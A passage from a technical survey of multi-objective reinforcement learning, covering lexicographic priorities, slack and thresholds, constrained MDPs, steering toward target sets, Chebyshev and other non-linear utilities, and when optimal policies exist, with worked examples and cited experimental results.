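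Their algorithm computes a policy for each context as if that context applied everywhere. In each state, the combined policy then takes the action given by the policy for that state's context. The combined policy can loop, because each separate policy is computed without accounting for the different priorities in other contexts. For example, the fastest route from one junction may go through a second junction, where another context applies and the smoothest route leads back to the first. The car then drives back and forth for ever, although either policy alone would have reached the destination.

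The algorithm detects such conflicts by looking for states from which the combined policy cannot reach the goal. To repair them, it ranks the contexts and recomputes the policy for the lowest-ranked context involved in a conflict and any ranked below it, while keeping the actions in higher-ranked contexts fixed. If a conflict remains, it includes the next higher context and tries again. The method assumes that a policy without conflicts exists.

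Rustagi and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulations of an underwater robot that collects samples, a warehouse robot and a taxi. They also tried a version that inferred the context of each state from ten expert demonstrations:

| Task | Conflicts without repair | Goal reached without repair | Goal reached with repair | Goal reached with inferred contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater robot | 19.8% | 88.4% | 100% | 97.2% |
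| Warehouse robot | 34.2% | 83% | 100% | 96.4% |
| Taxi | 6.7% | 95.2% | 100% | 62.8% |

The repair removed every conflict, including those in the version with inferred contexts. That version still missed some goals because it assigned some states to the wrong context and the conflict test requires only some chance of reaching the goal. Its results on the taxi task also had a reported spread of about 36 percentage points.

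### A reward that does not preserve the priority

Some rewards described as lexicographic do not follow lexicographic order. *EvoIdeator* (2026) describes a language model trained to write research proposals. Another model judges each proposal against nine yes-or-no criteria. Five are primary: grounding in earlier work, feasibility, a clear problem, attention to risks, and a sound method. Four are secondary: layout, writing, innovation, and length. The stated aim is a strict hierarchy in which a proposal must satisfy the primary criteria before the secondary ones count.

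If a proposal meets $p$ primary and $q$ secondary criteria, its reward is

$$r=\begin{cases}p & \text{if } p\ge 4,\\ p+q & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This formula reverses the priority in many cases:

| Primary criteria met | Secondary criteria met | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 |

A proposal that meets three primary criteria and all the secondary ones gets a reward of 7, more than one that meets all nine criteria. If it also met a fourth primary criterion, its reward would fall to 4. A proposal that meets no primary criteria can tie with one that meets four. When proposals meet four or five primary criteria, the secondary criteria don't affect the reward, so they don't break ties between proposals that meet the same number of primary criteria, though they should.

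For single proposals, the reward $5p+q$ would preserve the priority, because one more primary criterion would outweigh all four secondary ones. It would not preserve the priority for averages over many proposals, because the difference in the average of $p$ can be arbitrarily small, so a difference in the average of $q$ can outweigh it.

The test results don't show that the model learned a strict priority either. *EvoIdeator* interprets its model's low scores for innovation and length as the expected result of putting scientific rigour first. But another judge found that the trained model met an average of only about 1.5 primary criteria in first drafts and 3.2 after one round of feedback. If the judge used in training was similarly strict, most first drafts earned the plain total $p+q$, in which all nine criteria count equally. Among the secondary criteria, the trained model also scored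 higher after feedback than the original model on writing (0.99 versus 0.92) and innovation (0.47 versus 0.41), and lower only on length (0.18 versus 0.33).

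## Thresholds, slack and constraints

Under a strict order of priorities, no gain on the second objective can justify a loss on the first. In *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015) object that this excludes reasonable trade-offs, such as accepting a minimal risk for a large saving. Shakerinava and colleagues describe an agent that must reach a target on the far side of an unsafe region. The agent goes all the way round if safety has strict priority, but can take a shorter path through part of the region if the user allows some risk.

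### Three ways to relax a priority

Strict priority also works badly in the problem that Gábor and colleagues call Leibniz's ass, in which a donkey has two plates of food and nobody can steal from either while it stands between them. If guarding comes first, the donkey stays in the middle and starves, and if eating comes first, it eats as much as it can and considers the risk of theft only to break ties.

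There are three common ways to relax the priority on food:

- A threshold $t$ makes food count only up to the amount the donkey needs. The agent compares $\min(v_1,t)$ first, and looks at the second objective only if these capped values tie. This is the thresholded lexicographic order.
- Slack $\delta$ lets the donkey eat up to $\delta$ less than the most it could eat, if this reduces theft.
- A constraint requires the donkey to eat at least a given amount. Among the policies that satisfy it, the agent chooses one that loses the fewest plates.

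A threshold and a constraint at the same level select the same policies if the donkey can get enough food. If it can't, the constrained problem has no solution, but the thresholded order selects a policy that gets as much food as possible. Slack always leaves at least one policy to choose from, but it doesn't guarantee that the donkey survives.

### Why slack can produce a cycle

Slack does not define an order on pairs of vectors. Suppose the slack is 1, and the agent compares two vectors on the second objective unless they differ by more than 1 on the first. Then:

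- $(0,3)$ beats $(0.6,2)$, because the first components differ by only 0.6 and 3 is more than 2.
- $(0.6,2)$ beats $(1.2,1)$ for the same reason.
- $(1.2,1)$ beats $(0,3)$, because the first components differ by 1.2.

An agent that kept replacing its current choice with a better one would go round this cycle forever.

Algorithms avoid the cycle by filtering the whole set of options at once. The highest first component here is 1.2, so the filter drops $(0,3)$, whose first component is more than 1 lower. Of the remaining two vectors, $(0.6,2)$ has the higher second component, so the agent chooses it.

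The filter always produces an answer, but the answer can depend on options that the agent doesn't choose. If $(1.2,1)$ becomes unavailable, the highest first component falls to 0.6, $(0,3)$ passes the filter, and the agent switches to it. The thresholded order avoids this problem because it compares every vector with the same fixed level.

### Slack per decision and slack for the whole policy

Wray and colleagues apply the filter separately in each state, like the tolerance in lexicographic Q-learning. The user chooses a total slack $\delta_i$ for objective $i$, and the algorithm drops every action whose value is more than $\eta_i=(1-\gamma)\,\delta_i$ below that of the best remaining action. Even if the agent gives up $\eta_i$ at every step, it loses at most $\delta_i$ in total compared with the best value the earlier filters allow.

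This guarantee limits the sacrifice, but it says nothing about how much the agent gains in return. In the one-state example with the first objective ranked first, taking $a_3$ once and then returning to $a_1$ costs 2 on the first objective, and taking $a_2$ once costs 3. The table compares the filter with the best use of the same slack over the whole policy:

| Total slack | Slack per decision | Result of the filter | Best use of the total slack |
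|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.5 | (30, 0) | (15, 15) |
| 20 | 2 | (10, 10) | (10, 20) |
| 30 | 3 | (0, 30) | (0, 30) |

With a slack of 15, the filter excludes both alternatives to $a_1$, although the agent could take $a_2$ half the time without exceeding the slack. With a slack of 20, the filter admits $a_3$, and the agent takes it at every step. The agent then gives up all 20 units on the first objective and gets only half the possible gain on the second.

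In *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*, Miura, Wray and Zilberstein (2022) argue that the local filters in the earlier method, which two of them had helped to develop, restrict the actions too much. They cite a result by Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein that the outcome can be arbitrarily worse than the optimum. They instead apply the slack to the policy's value from the start state, minimising the first cost, then the second while keeping the first within $\delta_1$ of its minimum, and so on.

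The best policy may then have to randomise. In their example, one path to the goal costs $(0,1)$ and another costs $(1,0)$. With a slack of 0.3 on the first cost, a deterministic policy must still take the first path, but a randomised policy can take the second path 30% of the time, which reduces the expected second cost from 1 to 0.7.

When Miura and colleagues increased the slack in a simulated search for a survivor, the local filter's results jumped, whereas the new method traded one cost for the other more gradually. On three simulated race tracks, both methods reached similar costs, but the local filter's costs fluctuated more.

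The local filter has the advantage of being a simple change to value iteration. Wray and colleagues tested it on road maps of parts of ten American cities, with a car that can drive itself on larger roads. Travel time had priority while the driver was alert, with a slack of ten seconds, and fatigue had priority once the driver was tired. On a map of central Boston, the car took a direct route when the driver was alert and a longer route, which it could drive itself, when the driver was tired. Computation took 1.1 to 4.4 times as long as for a weighted sum. For New York, the largest map, a graphics processor reduced the computation time from about four and a half hours to nine minutes.

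Because priorities vary between groups of states, the convergence proof must also assume that the group with the largest error settles first and then stays fixed. Wray and colleagues also prove that the resulting policy is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which each group of states is a player, so no group can gain by changing only its own actions. But the game caps every player's payoff at the level the slack permits, so any policy within the slack already gives all the players their maximum. The result therefore adds little to the bound on losses.

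### Capping before averaging

A threshold is harder to use in a Bellman backup, because capping values before averaging them can give a different result from capping their average. Suppose the donkey needs 10 units of food, and an action leads with equal probability to a state where it will get 20 units and a state where it will get none. The average is 10, which is enough. If the algorithm caps each state's value at 10 before averaging, it computes 5 and rejects the action.

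Gábor and colleagues' method for the donkey makes this error. They replace the constraint on food with a capped value that satisfies

$$\hat v(s)=\min\Bigl(t,\ r(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,\pi(s),s')\,\hat v(s')\Bigr),$$

where $r(s)$ is the food that the donkey eats immediately. They revised the paper in 2004 after Peter Geibel pointed out a problem with the conversion. The revised version explains that $\hat v$ is only a lower bound. If $\hat v(s)$ reaches the threshold, the policy does provide enough food, but other policies may provide enough without passing this test, so the method can miss the best one.

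Discounting causes a similar error even when nothing is random. If $\gamma=0.9$ and the donkey must take one step to reach a state worth 20 units, the true value is 18. The formula caps the 20 at 10 before discounting, so it gets 9, which is below the threshold.

### Thresholds in Q-learning

Thresholded lexicographic Q-learning stores the full value vectors and applies the cap only when it compares actions. This avoids capping values before averaging them, but the agent still chooses actions one state at a time. The state also has to include a summary of the rewards collected so far, because they count towards the threshold.

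Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments*, studied what goes wrong on a small problem called Space Traders. A ship flies from planet A to planet B and back, and can choose one of three routes on each leg:

| Route | Chance of success, either leg | Mean time, A to B | Mean time, B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
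| Indirect | 100% | 12 | 10 |
| Direct | 90% | 5.5 | 7.9 |
| Teleport | 85% | 0 | 0 |

The user wants the fastest policy that completes the round trip at least 88% of the time. The best of the nine deterministic policies flies out directly and returns indirectly. It succeeds 90% of the time and takes 14.5 time units on average.

A learner that decides separately at B does not find this policy. At B, the direct and indirect routes both exceed the threshold, so it chooses the direct one, which is faster. If the ship also took the direct route out, it would complete only 81% of round trips, so the learner has to choose the indirect route out. This gives the same 90% success rate but takes 19.9 units of time.

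Ding and colleagues trained the basic algorithm 20 times, for 20,000 episodes each. It ended with the best policy once and with the slower one 13 times. In two runs it ended with a policy that succeeds only 85% of the time.

These other errors came from noisy estimates. Near a threshold, a small error can make the agent choose a policy with a very different value vector, whereas in ordinary Q-learning it can only make the agent choose an action that is nearly as good as the best. When Ding and colleagues gradually reduced the step size to zero, the noise faded and all 20 runs ended with the slower policy, which was still the wrong one.

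They tried three repairs, with both a constant and a shrinking step size:

| Method | Best policy found, constant step size | Best policy found, shrinking step size |
|---|---|---|
| Basic algorithm | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Penalty for failure | 10 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Penalty for failure, with an extra state | 0 of 20 | not reported |
| Statistics on other episodes | 15 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Statistics on other episodes, with travel times swapped | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
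| Choice among complete policies | 14 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The first repair is to give a reward of −1 on the success objective when the ship is lost, and to lower the threshold to 0.76 to match. After flying directly to B, the agent now has an accumulated expected reward of −0.1. The direct route back would bring the total to 0.7, below the threshold, so the agent takes the indirect route. But this works only if the penalty comes immediately after the risky action. When Ding and colleagues inserted an extra state between the direct route and its possible failure, the agent again reached B with an expected reward of zero, and it did not find the best policy in any run.

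The second repair, called MOSS, also records how often the agent reaches each state and the average return of episodes that never reach it. It uses these statistics to estimate each action's effect on the average over all episodes. MOSS solved the original problem. But when Ding and colleagues swapped the travel times between the two legs, which made it best to fly out indirectly and return directly, the algorithm kept choosing the reverse. Its statistics included exploratory episodes in which the ship never reached B, so the direct route back looked too risky.

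In the third repair, the agent chooses one of the nine complete policies before each episode. This removes the separate decision at B, so the remaining failures must come from noise. In one run, a few lucky trips raised the estimated success rate of flying directly both ways above 88%, although its true rate is 81%. With a shrinking step size, every run succeeded. The method is impractical for larger problems, which have too many deterministic policies.

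Ding and colleagues recommend methods that adjust the policy as a whole. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes one such method, Lexicographic Projection Optimization. It also proposes fixes that improve the practical performance of existing thresholded methods in many cases.

The best policy for Space Traders also changes if the ship may randomise. The ship should teleport on 80% of outward trips, fly indirectly on the rest, and always return indirectly. This policy succeeds exactly 88% of the time and takes 11.2 units of time on average, compared with 14.5 for the best deterministic policy. Linear programming finds such policies directly when the agent knows the transition probabilities.

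### Constrained Markov decision processes

A constrained Markov decision process maximises one objective subject to minimum levels $c_i$ for the others. With the occupancy measure $x(s,a)$ as the unknown, the problem is to

$$\text{maximise }\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)R_1(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{s,a}x(s,a)R_i(s,a)\ge c_i\ \text{ for } i\ge 2,$$

together with the equations that make $x$ an occupancy measure. Everything is linear in $x$, so the agent can find an optimal policy in polynomial time.

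In the one-state example, suppose the second objective must be at least 12. The problem is to maximise $3x_1+x_3$ subject to

$$3x_2+x_3\ge 12,\qquad x_1+x_2+x_3=10,$$

with no negative entries. The solution is $x_1=6$, $x_2=4$ and $x_3=0$, so the agent takes $a_1$ 60% of the time and $a_2$ otherwise. Its value vector is $(18,12)$. Among the constant policies, $a_1$ and $a_3$ give only 0 and 10 on the second objective. The only one that satisfies the constraint is $a_2$, with value $(0,30)$, so randomising raises the first objective from 0 to 18.

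An optimal policy needs only a little randomisation. A corner of the set of solutions has at most one positive entry for each visited state, plus one for each constraint. With a single constraint, the agent therefore has to randomise in at most one state, and only between two actions. However, Miura and colleagues note that finding the best deterministic stationary policy is NP-hard.

The linear programme has a variable for every state and action, so it too becomes impractical in large problems. Miura and colleagues therefore use a heuristic search that adds states only as they become relevant. On search-and-rescue problems with about 89 million states, ordinary linear programming solved none of 30 instances within an hour. The best version of the search solved 28 and generated about 3,300 states on average. The advantage disappears when most states are relevant or the heuristic is poor.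 On one racetrack problem, the simplest version of the search took 379 seconds, compared with 58 for linear programming.

### Dependence on the start state

In a constrained problem, the best action in a state can depend on where the process started. Suppose an agent in a room chooses between $(10,0)$ and $(0,10)$, after which the process ends, and the second objective must average at least 5. An agent that starts in the room does best by choosing each option half the time, which gives $(5,5)$.

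Now suppose the agent starts in a corridor, where a fair coin sends it either to this room or to a second room that always gives a reward of $(0,10)$. The second room alone provides the required average of 5, so the agent should always choose $(10,0)$ in the first room. Therefore, no single stationary policy is optimal from both starting points.

Shakerinava and colleagues attribute both the need to randomise and the dependence on the start state in constrained problems to a violation of the independence axiom. They add that these problems also violate continuity, which is the only axiom that lexicographic problems violate.

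The room example shows the failure. On its own, $(5,5)$ ranks above $(10,0)$ because only $(5,5)$ satisfies the constraint. The corridor mixes each vector equally with $(0,10)$, giving $(2.5,7.5)$ and $(5,5)$ respectively. Both mixtures satisfy the constraint, but the second has more of the first objective, so the ranking reverses.

The same reversal occurs in Space Traders. At B, the direct route ranks above the indirect one, but the indirect route ranks higher once the 10% chance of losing the ship on the way to B is included.

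The mixture $(18,12)$ ranks above both of its components, $(30,0)$, which violates the constraint, and $(0,30)$, which scores zero on the first objective. Independence would also make randomisation unnecessary, because no mixture could then rank above the better of its components.

### Steering the average into a target set

Constraints can also describe a target set, a region of vectors that the user finds acceptable. Mannor and Shimkin (2001), in *The Steering Approach for Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a way to learn policies that bring the long-run average reward into such a set. Mannor and Shimkin (2004), in *A Geometric Approach to Multi-Criterion Reinforcement Learning*, develop the method in more detail. It requires a reference state to which the process keeps returning. At each return, the agent does the following:

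1. It computes its average reward vector so far. If this is in the target set, it may follow any policy until the next return.
2. Otherwise, it finds the closest point in the target set and the direction $\mathbf{u}$ that leads there.
3. Until the next return, it follows a policy that maximises the scalar reward $\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{r}$.

In the one-state example, suppose the target is an average of at least 1.8 per step on the first objective and 1.2 on the second, which corresponds to $(18,12)$ in discounted value. If the agent starts with $a_1$, its average is $(3,0)$. Only the second objective is too low, so it takes $a_2$ and the average becomes $(1.5,1.5)$. Now only the first is too low, so it takes $a_1$, which gives $(2,1)$. Taking $a_2$ and then $a_1$ brings the average to exactly $(1.8,1.2)$. The agent reaches the target in five steps without randomising because it remembers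 its average.

The method builds on David Blackwell's theory of approachability from 1956, which concerns repeated games against an opponent who may do anything. A set is approachable if the player can make the average converge to it whatever the opponent does. For a closed convex set $K$, this is possible exactly when, for every direction $\mathbf{u}$,

$$v(\mathbf{u})\ \ge\ \inf_{\mathbf{m}\in K}\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{m},$$

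where $v(\mathbf{u})$ is the highest long-run average of $\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{r}$ that the player can guarantee. In an MDP without an opponent, a stationary policy can reach any approachable set, although it may have to randomise. Against an opponent, the player may need a policy that responds to the average so far.

Mannor and Shimkin prove that a finite number of the infinitely many directions is enough to get within any chosen distance $\varepsilon$ of the target. With $k$ objectives, the number needed grows at most in proportion to $(1/\varepsilon)^k$. Their algorithm runs a separate single-objective learner for each direction, so it doesn't need a Bellman equation for vectors. In a simulated greenhouse with a target region for temperature and humidity, nine directions were enough to bring the average to the edge of the region, despite an opponent trying to push it away.

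Mannor and Shimkin use a family of nested target sets to solve constrained problems, where the best attainable value is unknown. Each set imposes the same constraints but requires a different minimum reward. The agent estimates the highest minimum it can reach and steers towards the corresponding set, while still exploring the other directions. They contrast this with the algorithm of Gábor and colleagues, which searches only for deterministic policies.

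The method was tested on a queue with room for nine messages, in which a message arrived with probability 0.5 at each step. The agent could set the service rate to 0.5 or 0.8. Its reward was half the number of empty places, and the average service rate had to stay below a limit. The estimated best reward rose with the limit, from 3.45 at 0.55 to 3.92 at 0.65 and 4.02 at 0.75.

Steering works for long-run averages because the effect of any early mistake eventually fades. In a discounted problem, the first rewards count most, and later ones may be too small to make up for an early mistake. Mannor and Shimkin leave the extension to discounted rewards for future work.

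## Non-linear utility functions and fairness

A constraint divides value vectors into acceptable and unacceptable ones, but users often want to rank the acceptable ones by how well they balance the objectives. A utility function $u$ assigns a number to every value vector, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest $u(\mathbf{V}^\pi)$. In the one-state example, a non-linear function can rank $(15,15)$ strictly above both $(30,0)$ and $(0,30)$, which no weighted sum can do. Here $u$ applies to average returns, a criterion called scalarised expected returns (SER). Hayes and colleagues advise applying it to each run's return instead when users care about single outcomes.

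### The Chebyshev function

A utility function is strictly increasing if raising one component of a vector, without lowering any other, always raises the utility. Roijers and colleagues find it hard to think of a natural reward for which this condition fails. The best policies under a strictly increasing utility function are always on the Pareto front.

The Chebyshev function (also spelled Tchebycheff) penalises distance from an ideal point $\mathbf{p}$. Each component of $\mathbf{p}$ is the highest value the agent could attain if it pursued that objective alone. For weights $\mathbf{w}$ and a small positive $\varepsilon$,

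$$u(\mathbf{V}) = -\max_i\, w_i\,|p_i - V_i| \;-\; \varepsilon\sum_i w_i\,|p_i - V_i| .$$

The maximum depends only on the objective with the largest weighted gap, so without the small sum, improving any other objective would leave the utility unchanged. The sum makes the function strictly increasing below the ideal point.

Roijers and colleagues use this function to show how the Bellman equation fails. Let $\mathbf{p}=(3,3)$, $\mathbf{w}=(0.5,0.5)$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, with no discounting. An agent that receives $(0,3)$ and then $(3,0)$ has a total of $(3,3)$, which equals the ideal point and has utility 0. But each reward on its own has a largest weighted gap of 1.5 and a utility of $-1.515$, for a sum of $-3.03$. The Bellman equation requires the value of a sequence to be the sum of its parts, so an agent that applied $u$ at every step would be solving a different problem.

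### Optimising over occupancy measures

As with the smaller component earlier, the remedy is to choose the whole policy at once, by maximising $u\bigl(\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\mathbf{R}(s,a)\bigr)$ over the polytope of occupancy measures $x$. For the Chebyshev function, Perny and Weng, in *On Finding Compromise Solutions in Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes*, write this as a linear programme with one extra variable $z$ for the largest gap:

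$$\text{minimise } z + \varepsilon\sum_i \lambda_i(p_i - V_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad z \ge \lambda_i(p_i - V_i)\ \text{ for every } i,$$

where $V_i=\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)R_i(s,a)$ and $x$ satisfies the occupancy equations. No absolute values are necessary because no policy exceeds the ideal point. The scaled weight $\lambda_i$ is the user's weight $w_i$ divided by the range of objective $i$. Perny and Weng estimate the bottom of that range by the lowest value the objective takes when the agent optimises one of the objectives alone.

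In the one-state example, the ideal point is $(30,30)$ and both ranges are 30. With $w_1=w_2=1$, and leaving out the tiny $\varepsilon$ term, the problem is to minimise $z$ subject to

$$30z \ge 30 - 3x_1 - x_3,\qquad 30z \ge 30 - 3x_2 - x_3,\qquad x_1+x_2+x_3=10 .$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $60z \ge 30 + x_3$, so $z$ is at least one half. It reaches one half only if $x_3=0$ and $x_1=x_2=5$, which gives the value vector $(15,15)$. Dividing each $x_i$ by the state's total occupancy of 10 gives the policy, which takes $a_1$ and $a_2$ with probability one half each.

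Changing the weights now gradually shifts the balance between the two objectives. If $w_1=2$ and $w_2=1$, the solution is $(20,10)$, and the agent takes $a_1$ two thirds of the time. A weighted sum with the same weights would give $(30,0)$.

The maximin problem has the same form. The agent maximises $t$ subject to $V_i\ge t$ for every objective. In the one-state example, this is the programme solved earlier. When all objectives have the same weight, range and ideal value, maximising the smallest component is the same problem as minimising the largest gap to the ideal value.

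Perny and Weng tested their programme on a robot moving through a grid, with random rewards on two conflicting objectives. Over 100 random problems, weighted sums mostly produced lopsided values and Chebyshev policies balanced ones. They then made the start state harder by adding 5 to one randomly chosen objective for each action. This made every deterministic policy lopsided, but the Chebyshev policies stayed balanced because they could randomise. The Chebyshev function rewards balance, so these tests show that the method works, but not whether users would prefer the results.

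The best policy depends on the start state, as it does in constrained problems. Ogryczak, Perny and Weng (2013) show this for a related notion of compromise in *A Compromise Programming Approach to Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes*. They also use linear programming, and apply their method to robot navigation and inventory management.

The same three researchers had earlier proposed ordered weighted regret, which counts every gap, not only the largest. The agent calculates how far each objective falls short of its ideal value, sorts these regrets from largest to smallest, and adds them up with decreasing weights. With weights of two thirds and one third, $(15,15)$ has a weighted regret of 15. The vector $(30,0)$ has regrets of 30 and 0, so its weighted regret is 20, the same as that of $(10,10)$. Putting all the weight on the largest regret gives the Chebyshev order again, apart from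 the $\varepsilon$ term.

### What concavity provides

A utility function is concave if the utility of an average is always at least the average of the utilities. The Chebyshev function (below the ideal point) and the function that returns the smallest component are concave. If the agent may randomise, the feasible set is convex, and maximising a concave function over a convex set is tractable because every local optimum is also a global one. If the function is the minimum of finitely many linear functions, a linear programme can solve the problem.

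For smooth concave functions, the agent can reuse an ordinary MDP solver. Take $u(\mathbf{V})=\log V_1+\log V_2$, and suppose that the current policy in the one-state example is worth $(20,10)$. Then:

1. A small increase in $V_1$ raises the utility at the rate $1/20$, and a small increase in $V_2$ at the rate $1/10$. The solver uses these rates as weights and finds that always taking $a_2$, worth $(0,30)$, is best.
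2. The agent mixes this policy with its current one. The best mixture gives the new policy a probability of one quarter and is worth $(15,15)$.
3. At $(15,15)$ both rates are $1/15$. No policy has a higher weighted sum than the current one, which for a concave function proves that the current policy is optimal.

This procedure is the conditional gradient method, or Frank–Wolfe. Larger problems usually take many rounds, and the agent approaches the optimum gradually.

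If the utility function is instead convex, such as $V_1^2+V_2^2$, some corner of the feasible set is always optimal, so the agent doesn't need to randomise. However, many corners can be local optima, and an algorithm may have to compare them all. The Bellman equation can fail even when the utility function is concave. For example, the function that returns the smaller component is concave, but backward induction still fails with it in the example of the two rooms.

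Roijers and colleagues argue that with a non-linear function, the agent may also benefit from remembering its past rewards. In their example, an agent that maximises the smaller component reaches a state with either $(5,0)$ or $(3,3)$ already collected, then chooses between $(0,5)$ and $(4,4)$. It should choose $(0,5)$ after $(5,0)$ and $(4,4)$ after $(3,3)$. If both histories are equally likely, this policy averages $(6,6)$, while the best deterministic policy without memory averages $(8,5.5)$. However, choosing by a fair coin toss without memory also averages $(6,6)$. When only average returns matter, the agent can use memory instead of randomisation, but memory never gives a better result.

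### Chebyshev Q-learning

Linear programming requires a known model. Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé instead used the Chebyshev function in Q-learning. Their agent takes the action whose stored vector is closest to the ideal point. This non-linear rule found more of the Deep Sea Treasure front than weighted sums did, but not all of it.

Even so, the rule has no guarantee, because the stored vectors describe only the rewards still to come. Suppose a user cares equally about time and treasure, each scaled by its range, and the ideal is a treasure of 124 after one move. From the starting position, the best target is the treasure worth 50, which takes 14 moves. Its largest gap from the ideal is $13/18$, or 0.72, compared with 1 for the farthest treasure.

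The comparison has changed by the time the submarine is one move from the treasure worth 50. That treasure has no gap in time and a gap of $74/123$, or 0.60, in value. The farthest treasure is six moves away, with a gap of $5/18$, or 0.28, in time and none in value. An agent that follows the rule therefore turns away and takes 19 moves in total to reach the farthest treasure, which was the worse of the two when judged from the start. With other weights the agent finds intermediate treasures, but not necessarily the ones its weights favour. In the one-state example, the same rule with equal weights leads to $(10,10)$, as did the earlier backup on the smaller component.

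### Policy gradients and smooth Chebyshev objectives

Policy-gradient methods avoid ranking actions in each state. For a policy with parameters $\theta$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta\, u(\mathbf{V}) = \sum_i \frac{\partial u}{\partial V_i}\,\nabla_\theta V_i .$$

Each update is therefore an ordinary policy-gradient step for a weighted sum, with the same changing weights as in the conditional gradient method. But the agent has to estimate $\mathbf{V}$ to compute the weights, and errors in that estimate can bias the step. Also, a function that is concave in $\mathbf{V}$ is generally not concave in $\theta$, so convergence to the best policy needs a separate proof.

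The Chebyshev function adds a third difficulty. Apart from the $\varepsilon$ term, all the weight falls on the objective with the largest gap, and it jumps to another objective as soon as their order changes. Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026), in *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, use a smooth version that Lin and colleagues had developed for general multi-objective optimisation:

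$$u_\mu(\bar{\mathbf{r}}) = -\mu\log\sum_i \exp\Bigl(\frac{w_i(z_i-\bar r_i)}{\mu}\Bigr).$$

Here $\bar r_i$ is the return on objective $i$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $z_i$ is an ideal value slightly above 1. The function approaches the Chebyshev function as $\mu$ approaches zero and behaves more like a weighted sum as $\mu$ grows.

Suppose the agent in the one-state example takes $a_1$ 60% of the time and $a_2$ otherwise, so that the rescaled returns are 0.6 and 0.4. With equal weights, the gradient divides its attention as follows:

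| $\mu$ | Weight on first objective | Weight on second objective |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 52% |
| 0.1 | 27% | 73% |
| 0.01 | less than 0.01% | more than 99.99% |

With a small $\mu$, the leading objective gets almost no feedback, while a large $\mu$ barely corrects the imbalance. A fixed $\mu$ is hard to choose because returns change during training. The new algorithm, PASTA, adds the smooth function to PPO and lowers $\mu$ over the course of training, but temporarily raises it when the objectives' gradients conflict.

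Murillo-González and colleagues tested PASTA on a ground robot that searches an area while limiting its exposure, on quadrotors that avoid moving obstacles, and on simulated robot benchmarks. They report that PASTA found policies that weighted sums missed and trained more reliably than non-linear functions with a fixed shape. They attribute the failure of weighted sums to concave regions of the Pareto front. The front has no such regions when randomisation is unrestricted, but a single neural network may not be able to represent every mixture of policies, so the front of the policies it can represent can still be concave.

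PASTA learns one policy for one set of weights and is supported only by experiments. According to Murillo-González and colleagues, an earlier method by Qiu, Zhang and colleagues rewrites the Chebyshev problem as a nested minimisation and maximisation, explores optimistically, and has a proven bound on how much experience it needs. It also extends to the smooth version of the problem.

### When an optimal policy exists

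All these methods assume that an optimal policy exists. *An Analytical Study of Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Lopez-Sanchez, 2024) proves that one does in any finite MOMDP if the utility function is continuous and the start state is fixed. The feasible set is closed and bounded, so a continuous function has a maximum on it, and some stationary policy, possibly randomised, attains that maximum.

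A strictly increasing utility function does not guarantee that an optimal policy exists. The counterexample in *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Rodriguez-Soto, 2026) is a single choice between rewards of $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The utility is $\tfrac{x}{2}+y$, plus a bonus of 1 if $x$ is above zero. An agent that takes the first action with probability $p>0$ gets a utility of $2-\tfrac{p}{2}$, so a smaller $p$ is always better. But at $p=0$ the bonus disappears and the utility drops to 1, so no policy is optimal. The practical harm is small, since $p=0.01$ gives a utility within 0.005 of the unattainable limit of 2. The 2024 paper used $1/|x-y|$ for the same purpose, but that function isn't increasing, since raising $x$ from 2 to 3 when $y=1$ halves it.

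A more serious problem arises when the user wants one policy to be optimal from every state. Suppose the agent first receives $(1,0)$ and then chooses between $(2,20)$ and $(3,1)$, without discounting, and that its utility is $\sqrt{x^2+1}+\tfrac{y}{20}$. From the first state, $(3,1)$ is the better choice, because its total of $(4,1)$ has a utility of about 4.17, while the other total, $(3,20)$, has about 4.16. From the second state, where only the remaining reward counts, $(2,20)$ is better, with about 3.24 against 3.21. Randomising does not help because the function is convex. No policy is therefore optimal from both states, even though the function is smooth and strictly increasing.

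Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that a policy optimal from every state exists if $u(\mathbf{v})=h(g(\mathbf{v}))$, where $g$ is a weighted sum plus a constant and $h$ is strictly increasing. Because $h$ never changes which of two vectors has the higher utility, every such $u$ ranks vectors by a weighted sum. The theorem therefore adds no new orders to those given by linear functions, although they present the family as wider because it includes new formulas. This is expected, since only orders from convex cones are preserved by every backup.

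For the same family, Rodriguez-Soto shows that a policy that is optimal from the start remains optimal in the states it reaches. For other functions, he warns of "contradictory policies", which later take actions that are suboptimal by the user's own function, and he calls for algorithms that check each state. Such a check can detect the conflict but can't always remove it. In the two-room example, the best plan from the start fails the check in both rooms.

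### Which preferences a utility function can express

Some preferences have no utility function. The standard example is the lexicographic order on two objectives. For each value of $v_1$, a utility function would have to give $(v_1,1)$ a higher utility than $(v_1,0)$, which leaves an interval between the two utilities. The intervals for different values of $v_1$ could not overlap, so each of these uncountably many intervals would contain a different rational number. This is impossible because there are only countably many rational numbers.

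In any one finite MOMDP, a weaker match between the utility function and the user's preferences may be enough. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues call a utility function quasi-representative if it has the same optimal policies in each state as the preferences do. They prove that such a function exists whenever the preferences are complete and transitive and each state has a best attainable vector. To construct it, they collect the best vectors from all the states, number them in order of preference, and give every other vector a utility of zero.

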